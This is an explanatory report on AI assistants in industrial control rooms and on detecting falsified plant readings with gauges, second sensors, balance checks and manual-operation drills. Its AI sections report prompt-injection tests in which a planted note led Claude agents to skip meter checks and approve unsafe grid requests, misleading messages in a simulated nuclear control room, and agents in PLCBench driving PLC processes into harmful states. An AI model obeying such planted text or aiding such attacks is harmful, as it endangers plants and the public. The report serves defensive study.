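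## 2023 to 2026: AI assistants for operators, and AI in the hands of attackers

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now summarise alarms, query stored data and propose actions. They might detect false readings that people miss, but they might also repeat those readings confidently. For example, if a PLC no longer checks its alarm limits, an AI assistant that reads only the alarm list will report that nothing is wrong, as the operator would. Attackers use the same models, and one attacker has already used a model to find industrial equipment in the network of a Mexican water utility.

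### What language models do for operators

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with Australia's cyber security agency and partners in five other countries, places the typical use of language models in business systems, sometimes on data copied out of the control network. Closer to the equipment, plants typically use predictive models, for example to detect anomalies or forecast when a generator will need maintenance. The guidance also describes AI that gives operators recommendations, and notes that vendors increasingly build AI into their devices. It gives no figures for how many plants use these tools.

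Research prototypes go further. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), which presents a design for grid control rooms, cites eGridGPT for control-room support, ALLARMA for alarms and operational data, and GridMind for grid analysis and operations. In designs of this kind, ordinary engineering software usually does the physics calculations. The language model chooses which calculations to run, explains the results and may recommend an action. The existence of a prototype does not show that a control room relies on it.

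Some tests have used recorded or simulated attacks. *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs* (2026) paired a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside the plant. Over 1,400 time steps that included four attacks, neither of the two language models tested raised a false alarm, while a conventional detector wrongly flagged 273 steps. But fixed rules determined when the language model was consulted, and a filter discarded physically implausible reports, so the result is better evidence for the rules and the filter than for the language model's judgement.

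*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to propose responses to attacks in the SWaT water-treatment data. A forecasting program then predicted what each response would do to the plant and rejected unsafe ones. The combination did better than two conventional neural networks. However, recorded data do not change when the model decides to close a valve, so the test cannot confirm that the chosen responses would have worked.

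### Ways to mislead an assistant

An assistant depends on the same data as the operator. If the SCADA server records a tank level of 60 when the level is 90, the assistant will report 60. Like an anomaly detector, it could detect that accurate flow readings contradict the recorded level, but only if it receives those readings and compares them with that level.

Designers often add a safety check that simulates an AI's proposed action before anyone carries it out. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, points out that such checks usually rely on the same estimates and records as the AI. If the data are false, the AI can propose a dangerous action and the check can approve it, so their agreement doesn't show that the action is safe. Xia cites one earlier design that accepted 30% of unsafe actions when its records overstated the capacity of power lines by 20%.

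Missing data creates a different problem, because language models sometimes invent plausible values. Suppose the link to the tank fails when the level is 60 and rising by one unit a minute. Twenty minutes later, an assistant might give the stored value of 60 as the current level, or calculate that the level should now be 80. The calculation is more useful if the assistant labels it as an estimate. Without that label, the operator may not realize that the link is down. A denial of view would then have the effect of a manipulation of view, even though the attacker falsified no data.

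Assistants may also read shift logs, work orders and suppliers' notices. A language model receives both its instructions and its data as text and can confuse the two, so an attacker can plant instructions in a document, a method called prompt injection. An assistant therefore gives a new opportunity to an attacker who can write documents but cannot alter readings, because the contents of a work order do not affect a level display.

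An assistant that runs in a supplier's cloud also needs a working connection. Utilities in Ukraine and the United States disconnected their systems during attacks to keep intruders out, and the same step would cut off a cloud assistant. Losing the assistant is less dangerous than getting a false answer from it, because staff would notice the loss, but it would still hamper operators who had forgotten how to work without it.

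### Agents that checked a second meter

Xia tested whether AI agents would notice falsified grid data if they had a way to check it. The test used a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations. When these export more power, the voltage nearby rises, and it must stay within 5% of its nominal value. The operator had limited some installations' exports, and the agent had to decide on requests to relax those limits. It could approve a request fully or partly, reject it, or pass it to a person.

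The attacker falsified the data the solar installations reported and kept the changes consistent enough to pass the grid's bad-data tests, as in the attacks Liu and colleagues described in 2009. In the typical case, no reported voltage changed by more than about half a percent. A conventional safety check would have rejected 99% of the unsafe requests if the data had been accurate, but it approved 95% of them with the falsified data.

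On November 4, 2026, Xia ran three of Anthropic's Claude models through 1,500 trials. The models had tools for estimating the state of the grid, simulating an action and reading customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter. In the basic trials, nobody told the models to use the meters. The table compares the models with a simple program that relied on the estimate, and with the same program with an added safety check that used the meters.

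| Who decided | Unsafe requests that broke the limit: false solar data | With a misleading note added | With an error in the grid records instead | Requested power released in safe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that trusts the estimate | 100% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Same program with the meter-based check | 3% | 3% | 9% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 7% | 17% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 3% | 4% | 76% |
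| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68% |

The agents read the meters in 89 to 100% of trials, noticed voltages above the estimate, and reduced, rejected or escalated the requests. Across two versions of the attack, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the limit. Xia had expected them to fail as the trusting program did. The results are good evidence that a language model can detect a falsified view by comparing sources.

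The conditions were favourable, though, because each tool labelled the source of its data, and the meters gave true readings and were easy to reach. Many control rooms might have neither such labels nor such meters. The agents were also cautious, and released only about 70% of the power they could safely have allowed. An operator who loses the rest of that solar output every day may decide to use a less cautious assistant.

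The misleading note claimed that verification was not required. After reading it, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without checking a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar installations that had made the request rather than where the simulation predicted the largest rise. Opus was unaffected. These numbers are too small to rank the models, but they show that a sentence can make an agent skip a check it would otherwise have made.

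An accidental error in the records caused more trouble than the attack. Local grids carry power on three conductors, called phases, and in these trials the records assigned one solar installation to the wrong phase. The customer meters carried the same wrong labels, so comparing them with the estimate helped less. Giving the agents written rules for checking did not clearly help. Haiku's violations fell from four to one in 23 unsafe requests, while Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from zero to two. All of these differences could be due to chance.

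### Letting one reading overrule the estimate

The meter-based check worked because it could use a true reading to reject a change that the estimate showed as safe. Suppose the true voltage at a house is 1.040 times nominal, the false data make it appear to be 1.030, and the requested change will raise it by 0.015. The predicted voltage is 1.045 based on the estimate, which is under the limit of 1.050, but 1.055 based on the meter reading, so the check rejects the request.

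A grid operator might instead feed the meter reading into the state estimator as one more measurement. In Xia's tests, this typically moved the false estimate only 16% of the way back to the truth. In the example, the voltage would then appear to be 1.0316, the prediction would be 1.0466, and the request would still pass. When Xia adjusted both methods to the same target for wrongly rejected safe requests, 32% of unsafe requests passed with the estimator and 8% passed with the separate check. Setting the estimator to treat all solar data as unreliable removed most of this difference, but an operator would have to know in advance which data to distrust.

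An attacker who knew about the check could still get around it. The check used a true voltage but took the expected rise in voltage from a simulation, which depended partly on the false solar data. The attacker made the installations appear to be producing almost all they could, so the simulation predicted that relaxing the limits would change little. The check then approved 87% of unsafe requests. Xia corrected this by calculating the rise from the export limits that the operator had set, which reduced the share approved under the best remaining attack to 20%.

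In a further experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the corrected check as a tool. Haiku used it voluntarily in 93% of trials and Sonnet in 100%, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the check had wrongly approved, so better evidence would have helped these models more than stricter rules about consulting it.

### Errors that pass from one AI to another

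A plant may use several AI programs in a chain, each using the previous one's output without checking it. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a rural grid with three such programs. The first forecast demand and solar output, the second estimated voltages, and the third controlled the batteries and set limits on solar output. The researchers inserted errors into the messages between the programs, such as values on the wrong scale or from an earlier time.

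Only three of the 257 episodes with an early error, in the forecast or the voltage estimate, led to an unsafe action. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the last program's own output. In the worst case, a scaling error raised the voltage to 6.7% above nominal and pushed it past the 5% limit at seven points. Every measurement was correct at the time, and none of the programs reported an error.

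Bahi and Masrur then added a program that compares each message with the measurements and a model of the grid. With it, all voltages stayed within their limits on the test days, though simpler detectors did almost as well. The program mostly missed messages that were out of date but consistent with one another. A replay attack also delivers old data that are consistent, so a plant should not rely on this kind of check to detect one.

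Outsiders can also deceive teams of language models that run a plant. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading messages in a simulated nuclear control room caused the loss of a safety function in 8.7 to 12.1% of attack sessions, depending on the model.

### Operators who rely on the advice

In many designs, a person approves what the AI proposes. This protects the plant only if the person knows something the AI does not, or reasons better from the same data. At Three Mile Island, where several instruments together indicated an open valve, an assistant that combined their readings could have corrected the crew's mistake. In FirstEnergy's control room in 2003, an assistant that used only the empty alarm list and outdated data would have given the operators another reason to dismiss accurate telephone calls.

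Xia's agents sent their decisions straight to a simulated grid, so the experiment does not show how often a human operator would accept an agent's wrong approval or ignore its correct warning. Researchers could test this in a simulator by giving crews good and bad advice, with and without falsified displays, and recording how long the crews take to discover the true state of the plant.

Explanations may help operators judge advice, but they can also make wrong advice more persuasive. CISA and its partners call it an open question whether current methods of explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. The engineers in the small test by Wolsing and colleagues did better on real attacks than on a false alarm, so people may find it easier to confirm a correct warning than to reject a mistaken one. Those engineers were judging a detector's numbers, though, and a language model's written argument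 may be harder to doubt.

### The December 2025 guidance

In their guidance, CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and because made-up data in a model's output gives operators false information to act on. The agencies also warn that AI can raise false alarms that distract operators, and that staff who depend on it may lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

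The agencies advise plants to keep people involved in important decisions, to limit how far AI can actively control equipment without a person in the loop, and to set thresholds at which a system returns to ordinary automation or manual operation. They also advise plants to record each AI system's inputs and outputs, and to ask suppliers whether it can run without a constant internet connection and whether operators can switch it off.

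Human approval alone would not have stopped the attack in Xia's experiment, because an operator who looked only at the false estimate the program used would also have had reason to approve the action. The agencies also make a recommendation that is more useful here, which is to train staff to check AI output against other sources, including voltage readings, vibration sensors and their own senses. These checks would give the person approving an action some evidence that the AI may lack.

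The guidance also favours designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent connection back into it. This makes it harder for an intruder to reach the equipment through the assistant. False readings can still reach the assistant along with the true ones, however, and its advice can then lead an operator to send a harmful command, even if the assistant cannot send commands itself.

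All of this advice is voluntary. It also predates the experiments described above, so it does not specify how an assistant should weigh an independent reading against an estimate that contradicts it.

### AI and the knowledge an attacker needs

Green and colleagues found that attackers have had to piece together knowledge of the plant from many different files to falsify an operator's view. AI could make it easier to find those files, interpret them and fill the gaps by experiment, though the evidence is strongest for the early steps.

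Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an intrusion in January 2026 at the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker used Claude to explore the utility's office network and showed no real knowledge of industrial systems. Claude identified a server that connected the office network with the control systems, recognised its importance and researched ways in. The automated attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. Claude supplied enough industrial knowledge to choose a target, but the attack did not get far enough to show whether it could also supply the knowledge needed to attack the control systems themselves.

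Laboratory tests have gone further. In *PLCBench* (2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues connected four commercial PLCs to simulated processes and asked agents based on five families of language models to cause a harmful condition, such as an overfull tank. The agents had network access to the PLC and a description of the process, but not the control program or a list linking stored values to equipment. They held the process in the harmful condition for the required time in 75 of 240 runs. The strongest model succeeded with every combination of PLC and process.

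In 98 of the failed runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading from the PLC. In another 62, it changed a value that affected the process but could not sustain the harmful condition. More detailed process data helped with the second problem. In a matched comparison, agents that had changed a relevant value then succeeded in 64% of runs with the extra data and 44% without it. Zhou and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar equipment slows these agents but is not a lasting defence.

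The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a similar result. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in about three of ten attempts.

The goals in *PLCBench* concerned the process and did not cover what operators would see. Hiding an overfull tank would be an additional task, and it conflicts with the way the agents learned. An agent that changes a value to see what happens also changes the readings on the screen, and a real operator may respond. Zhou and colleagues did not include operators in their tests. An attacker who wanted to deceive operators from the start would have to learn the plant's behaviour without changing anything,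 from stolen files or recorded data.

Erba and colleagues showed that such learning is feasible for part of the task, using a neural network trained on normal recordings. A current model could probably also write a simple simulation of a tank from a week of data. It would have more trouble with measurements missing from its files. For example, an attacker who did not know about the separate level sensor on the two-tank rig would have left it showing the true level.

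Attackers have begun to use AI against controllers in the field. On August 19, 2026, the US NSA and other agencies warned of AI-generated attack scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, aimed at Siemens PLCs in the United States. The disguise could lead an administrator to overlook the scripts, but this is different from showing an operator false readings. The advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, 2026), lists safety incidents and damaged equipment among the possible consequences. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity so far as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

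Companies' own use of AI may also expose knowledge of their plants. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports Kaspersky's view that industrial firms are putting their OT problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the expertise collected there. Whether they do depends on how AI companies handle the data. A more immediate risk arises when a plant gathers its drawings, settings and process history in one place for its own assistant. CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use such a collection to plan a more targeted attack.

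On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns against "multiple critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement" since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), the tools automate the work from reconnaissance to data theft, while people still choose the targets and supervise. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been.

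The warning is therefore evidence that AI helps attackers break into networks and steal data, not that it helps them falsify displays. However, stolen data can help an attacker falsify a plant's displays. The drawings and signal lists that Green and colleagues advised plants to guard are often on office computers, and an attacker who has copied them can use an AI model to prepare a false display elsewhere without alerting anyone at the plant.

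## Independent measurements and the ability to run by hand

An attacker who uses stolen drawings to prepare a false display can falsify only the readings that pass through equipment the attacker controls. The attacker cannot reach a gauge on the wall of a tank, or a float that cuts off the inlet pump when the water gets too high. In 2015, Ukrainian crews likewise could look at each breaker and close it by hand. Since then, official advice has expanded beyond keeping intruders out to include keeping a second way to see and run the plant.

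*Cyber-Informed Engineering* (Anderson, Benjamin and colleagues, 2017) warned that isolated networks and obscure protocols might no longer be enough to protect critical equipment. In May 2025, CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* urged operators to practise running equipment by hand. That October, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set the more demanding goal of being able to cut vital systems off from all other networks for three months and still provide critical services. The two agencies and their partners then published joint advice on how to do this, which CISA (2026) announced on July 28.

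Plants have mostly moved the other way. In *Let's Talk About Why all This OT Stuff is Connected*, Carhart (2026) describes how industrial sites rapidly adopted remote connections over a decade. These connections save money, and some sites cannot do without them. Wind and solar farms consist of many scattered machines with unpredictable output, so grid operators need detailed readings and faster adjustments than a person could make. Crews cannot balance a modern grid by hand for long, although they can still close a breaker that way.

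### Gauges, second sensors and signal taps

The cheapest independent measurement is a gauge that a person reads at the site. Roxey's essay on the July 2026 water attacks, *Read the Gauge, Not the Screen*, recommends reading the gauge on a schedule and recording how far it differs from the screen. If the gauge normally reads 2 centimetres below the screen, the crew will know that a 30-centimetre gap is abnormal. The comparison exposes tampering anywhere between the sensor and the screen, and also at the sensor if the gauge has its own connection to the water.

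The main drawback of reading gauges by hand is the staff time it takes, especially at remote sites. A daily reading would also miss a tank that overflows in 40 minutes. Some local displays are not independent, because a panel beside the tank may only repeat the PLC's value. A gauge that takes its own measurement can still stick, and if it shares a pipe with the electronic sensor, one blockage can make both readings wrong.

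A second sensor wired to a different controller works continuously. It exposes a false signal from the main sensor or a false report from the main PLC, as the separate level sensor does on the two-tank rig. The plant has to buy and maintain another sensor, cable and controller. The two paths can still share a power supply, a network switch or the laptop that engineers use to calibrate both sensors.

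A second sensor may also be easy to attack. Control Global's *Critical infrastructures cannot be secured when process sensors are not secure* describes a 2021 review of a modern digital pressure transmitter for safety systems and its computers and calibration tools. The equipment could not meet 69 of 138 security requirements, including basic ones such as passwords. A plain float switch has no software to alter, but it shows only whether the water has reached one height.

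A plant can also record the main sensor's signal before it reaches the controller. Many sensors send an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If 4 milliamperes means an empty tank and 20 means a level of 4 metres, then 15.6 means 2.9 metres. A recorder on the wires would expose a controller that receives 15.6 milliamperes but reports 2.0 metres. Stuxnet replaced values inside the controller, so such a recorder would have received the true signals, except from any sensor whose calibration the malware had changed.

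Signal taps need extra hardware for every sensor, so a plant would probably reserve them for the few readings that matter most. They cannot reveal a false signal from the sensor itself.

| Second source | Reveals a false sensor signal? | Reveals a false report from the PLC? | Reveals a false value on the HMI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge with its own connection to the water | Yes, at the next visit | Yes, at the next visit | Yes, at the next visit |
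| Second sensor on another controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a separate display |
| Recorder on the sensor's wires | No | Yes | Yes, on a separate display |

The second reading has to reach people by a separate route, or an intruder on the SCADA server can change both values. That route might be a radio link, a mobile connection or a telephone call from someone at the site. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) defines physically separate networks as those that share no switches, routers or computers and whose backup power cannot be controlled from a less critical network. Two networks that look separate may still depend on the same clock, login system or data storage.

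Separate links are expensive over long distances, so many utilities rent them from a telephone company. The Directorate advises treating such links as hostile and encrypting the data with a dedicated device, not with the functions built into operational technology (OT) equipment. Encryption protects the readings from alteration but does not keep the link working. Two rented links may also share a cable, and cutting it would disable both.

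### Trips that work without an operator

A hardwired trip connects a simple sensor directly to a switch. In a tank 4 metres high, for example, a float at 3.8 metres could cut the power to the inlet pump. The trip works whatever the screen shows or the PLC commands. It reveals a false display only indirectly, when the pump stops while the screen shows a normal level.

The parts are cheap, but staff have to test the trip regularly because a float can corrode for years before anyone needs it. A trip that is too sensitive interrupts the water supply. A trip also guards only against the danger its designers had in mind, so a high-level float does not stop an attacker from emptying the tank or slowly wearing out the pump.

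According to Schneider Electric's *High availability control in water and wastewater* (2026), regulations require water utilities to keep local control if the main control system or its communications fail. Utilities have traditionally used either a second controller with a simpler program or a hardwired backup of relays and floats. But a backup that takes over only when the main controller stops won't help if that controller keeps running an altered program, so the float has to stay active even when the controller appears to be working normally. A second controller is also a weak backup if engineers load its program from the same infected computer they use for the main one.

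### Cyber-informed engineering

Cyber-informed engineering extends this reasoning to the whole plant. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, describe it as a way for engineers to identify the harm a skilled attacker could cause and change the design to prevent or limit it. They consider attackers who falsify a controller's inputs, rewrite its program or alter its commands. The aim is for the plant to avoid serious harm even if one of these attacks succeeds.

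Their analysis relates the quantity that can become dangerous to the equipment that can change it and the structure that contains it. For the tank, these are the water level, the inlet pump and the walls. Suppose the pump delivers 20 cubic metres an hour. An overflow pipe that can carry that flow to a safe drain would keep the pump room from flooding even if the attacker falsified the display and closed the outlet, though water could be wasted.

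*Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE)*, a report on Idaho National Laboratory's database of such measures, distinguishes them from security software because they act on the physical process or its control algorithm. The measures do not normally expose a falsified display, so a plant still needs independent readings. The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* presents this kind of engineering as an addition to ordinary cybersecurity.

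Adding an overflow pipe costs little while a tank is being designed but much more once the tank is in use. The analysis also takes time, because one control loop often affects others, and engineers may have to concentrate on the most important loops. They can overlook a danger, or someone can undo their work years later by installing a larger pump.

Roxey makes a related argument from nuclear safety, where designers must show that a plant stays safe without anything an adversary could take away. By that standard, automatic protection and manual operation are not separate safeguards if both depend on the controller's readings. This criticism applies strongly to a small water plant that relies on a single PLC, but less to one with a hardwired float and a gauge.

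### Checking a tank's level against its flows

A plant may already have enough meters to catch a false level without buying another sensor. Suppose a tank has vertical walls 4 metres high and a floor area of 10 square metres. The screen shows a steady level of 2.0 metres. One meter shows 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in, and another shows 17 flowing out. The tank should therefore gain 3 cubic metres an hour, and the level should rise by

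3 ÷ 10 = 0.3 metres an hour

After one hour the screen should show 2.3 metres, and after three hours 2.9. If the flow readings are right, the tank will overflow after 6 hours and 40 minutes. Engineers call this comparison of level and flow readings a mass balance or balance check. Unlike adding a secret test signal to the commands, it does not disturb the process.

The check has to allow for inaccurate meters. If each flow reading can be off by 1%, the difference between them can be off by at most 0.37 cubic metres an hour, or less than 4 centimetres of water. The missing 30 centimetres are far outside that margin, so something else is wrong, possibly a frozen level reading, a bad flow meter, a leak or an outlet without a meter. If the gauge on the wall shows 2.3 metres after an hour, the level on the screen is false. If it shows 2.0, the level on the screen is right, and the problem is a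 bad flow meter or water leaving unmetered.

An attacker would also have to falsify at least one flow to hide the rising water from the balance check. Reporting an inflow of 17 cubic metres would make the figures agree, but the treatment works upstream may have its own meter, which would still show 20 leaving for the tank. The attacker would have to change that reading too, and then perhaps the level reading for the works' own tank.

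Reporting an outflow of 20 would be easier, because it would make customers appear to use about 18% more water than they do, and few utilities could check that hour by hour. The outflow meter is therefore a good candidate for a separate path. If all three readings pass through one PLC, an attacker who controls its program can adjust them together, and the balance check adds little protection.

A patient attacker could also stay within the balance check's margin of error. With a hidden surplus of 0.37 cubic metres an hour, the tank would take about 54 hours to overflow. The balance check is quicker than a daily gauge reading but would miss a surplus this small. The gauge reading would catch it because the error builds up, reaching almost 90 centimetres after the first 24 hours.

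### When to stop trusting the screen

An operator who notices the mismatch does not need to know its cause to protect the tank. Stopping the inlet without need interrupts the supply and may lower the pressure in the mains, while failing to stop it may cause a flood. If p is the probability that the tank is really filling, D the cost of an overflow and S the cost of a needless stop, then stopping is the better choice when

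p × D > (1 − p) × S

If an overflow costs nine times as much as a needless stop, the operator should stop the inlet when p is above 10%. Sensors stick often enough that a clear mismatch could easily push p past that threshold. But with more than six hours left before the tank overflows, it makes more sense to send someone to read the gauge first. If the tank would overflow in 40 minutes and the site were an hour away, the operator should stop the inlet at once.

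Suspecting an attack takes more evidence because the remedy, disconnecting the plant, is more drastic. If the level sensor sticks four times a year and an attack comes once in ten years, only one frozen reading in 41 would be due to an attack. Disconnecting the plant every time would do more harm than good.

A second false reading makes an attack more likely. Suppose the crew finds that a chlorine sensor on the same PLC is wrong too, and that it also fails four times a year. Both sensors would fail on the same day by chance only about once in 23 years, so an attack would be a more likely explanation than coincidence. A faulty power supply or software update could also affect both readings, but even then the crew should stop relying on that PLC.

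Crews under pressure tend to find harmless explanations, as they did at Maroochy and at the smaller Polish heat plant, so it helps to agree beforehand on what should trigger a response. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a graduated plan with set criteria for each step. In its example, a fictitious electricity company first blocks remote workers, then cuts the links between its office and control networks, and completely isolates its vital systems only as the last step. The early steps cause little disruption, so the company can take them on weaker evidence.

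Isolation keeps an intruder from sending new commands but leaves an altered program running. Roxey notes that switching to manual does not help either if the crew still takes its readings from the falsified screen. Before anyone starts a pump by hand, someone has to establish the true water level from the gauge or another independent source. If the gauge and the screen disagree, Roxey advises believing the gauge and asking questions. That is a sensible starting point, but the crew should also check that the gauge moves when the water level changes.

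SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* states that 30% of the incidents Dragos responded to in 2025 began with a "hunch" that something was wrong, and that in most cases nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. A written log of gauge readings would at least show when the values on the screen began to differ from those at the tank.

### How many plants could run by hand

In November 2026 SANS published a survey of 696 people who work in industrial security. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34% said they were partly capable of this, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably said they were not capable or gave no answer.

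Forty-eight hours of running by hand is short compared with many ransomware outages. *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026) reports from the same survey that 31% of ransomware incidents put a facility or system out of action for eight to 30 days, and another 11% for one to three months. A plant that can run by hand for only two days would also fall far short of Australia's three-month goal.

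Security leaders were much more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers completely compromised their company's office network. 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% expected to manage for a time on manual controls.

The two sets of answers conflict less than the headlines suggest. The leaders answered a question about losing office computers, and many assumed that the control systems would survive, while the practitioners had to imagine losing central control. "For a time" could also mean less than 48 hours. SANS describes the group of leaders as smaller but does not give its size, so the leaders' percentages could be based on only a few dozen people.

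Still, the leaders' confidence is open to doubt. Only 14% reported routine technical testing, and Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, commented that an untested assumption does not count as a capability. Their programmes required enterprise IT security staff to join discussion-based exercises in 83% of cases, but required plant managers and frontline operators, who would run the equipment, in only 58%.

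All these figures are self-assessments. Seven vendors sponsored the survey, and several of them sell monitoring tools, but their commercial interest does not easily explain the 40% who did not know whether they could run by hand. Neither question covered falsified readings, and a plant that runs well without SCADA could still be slow to realise that its SCADA data are false.

### Drills and the rules behind them

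The SANS survey offers some evidence that drills help. Among organisations that test their recovery plans at least once a year and include control systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. These figures are expectations, and Hinton cites research by the data-security company Cohesity in which real recoveries took about twice as long as planned. Organisations that run drills may also have more money and staff to begin with. Only 29% test every year, and 16% have never formally tested.

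A real emergency can be a better test. During the attacks of July 2026, a crew in Braham, Minnesota, restarted its water plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The crew had time to spare because the town's water tower usually holds enough for two days. A plant without storage would have to restart faster to avoid interrupting the water supply.

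The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to test the isolation of all their vital systems, since testing only some may miss a hidden dependency. It also recommends keeping the plan on paper. Key employees can also be a hidden dependency. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two of them would delay their response or put it at severe risk. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that SANS therefore recommends annual tests with the operators who would run the plant by hand.

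Much of this is voluntary in the United States. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that CISA's CI Fortify programme is not binding, though courts and insurers may later ask whether a company followed it. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that CISA had begun pilot assessments of whether operators can work in isolation. A federal law requires water systems to assess risks and prepare emergency plans, but Roxey points out that it covers only systems serving at least 3,300 people. Braham, with about 1,700 people, is exempt, as are most American water systems.

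A drill that starts with a blank screen prepares a crew only for lost readings. To prepare the crew for false readings, a trainer could have a simulator show a steady 2.0 metres while the simulated tank fills, and time how long it takes someone to ask for a gauge reading. The trainer should also run sessions in which the screen is right and a flow meter is wrong, so that the crew doesn't learn to shut down the plant at every mismatch.
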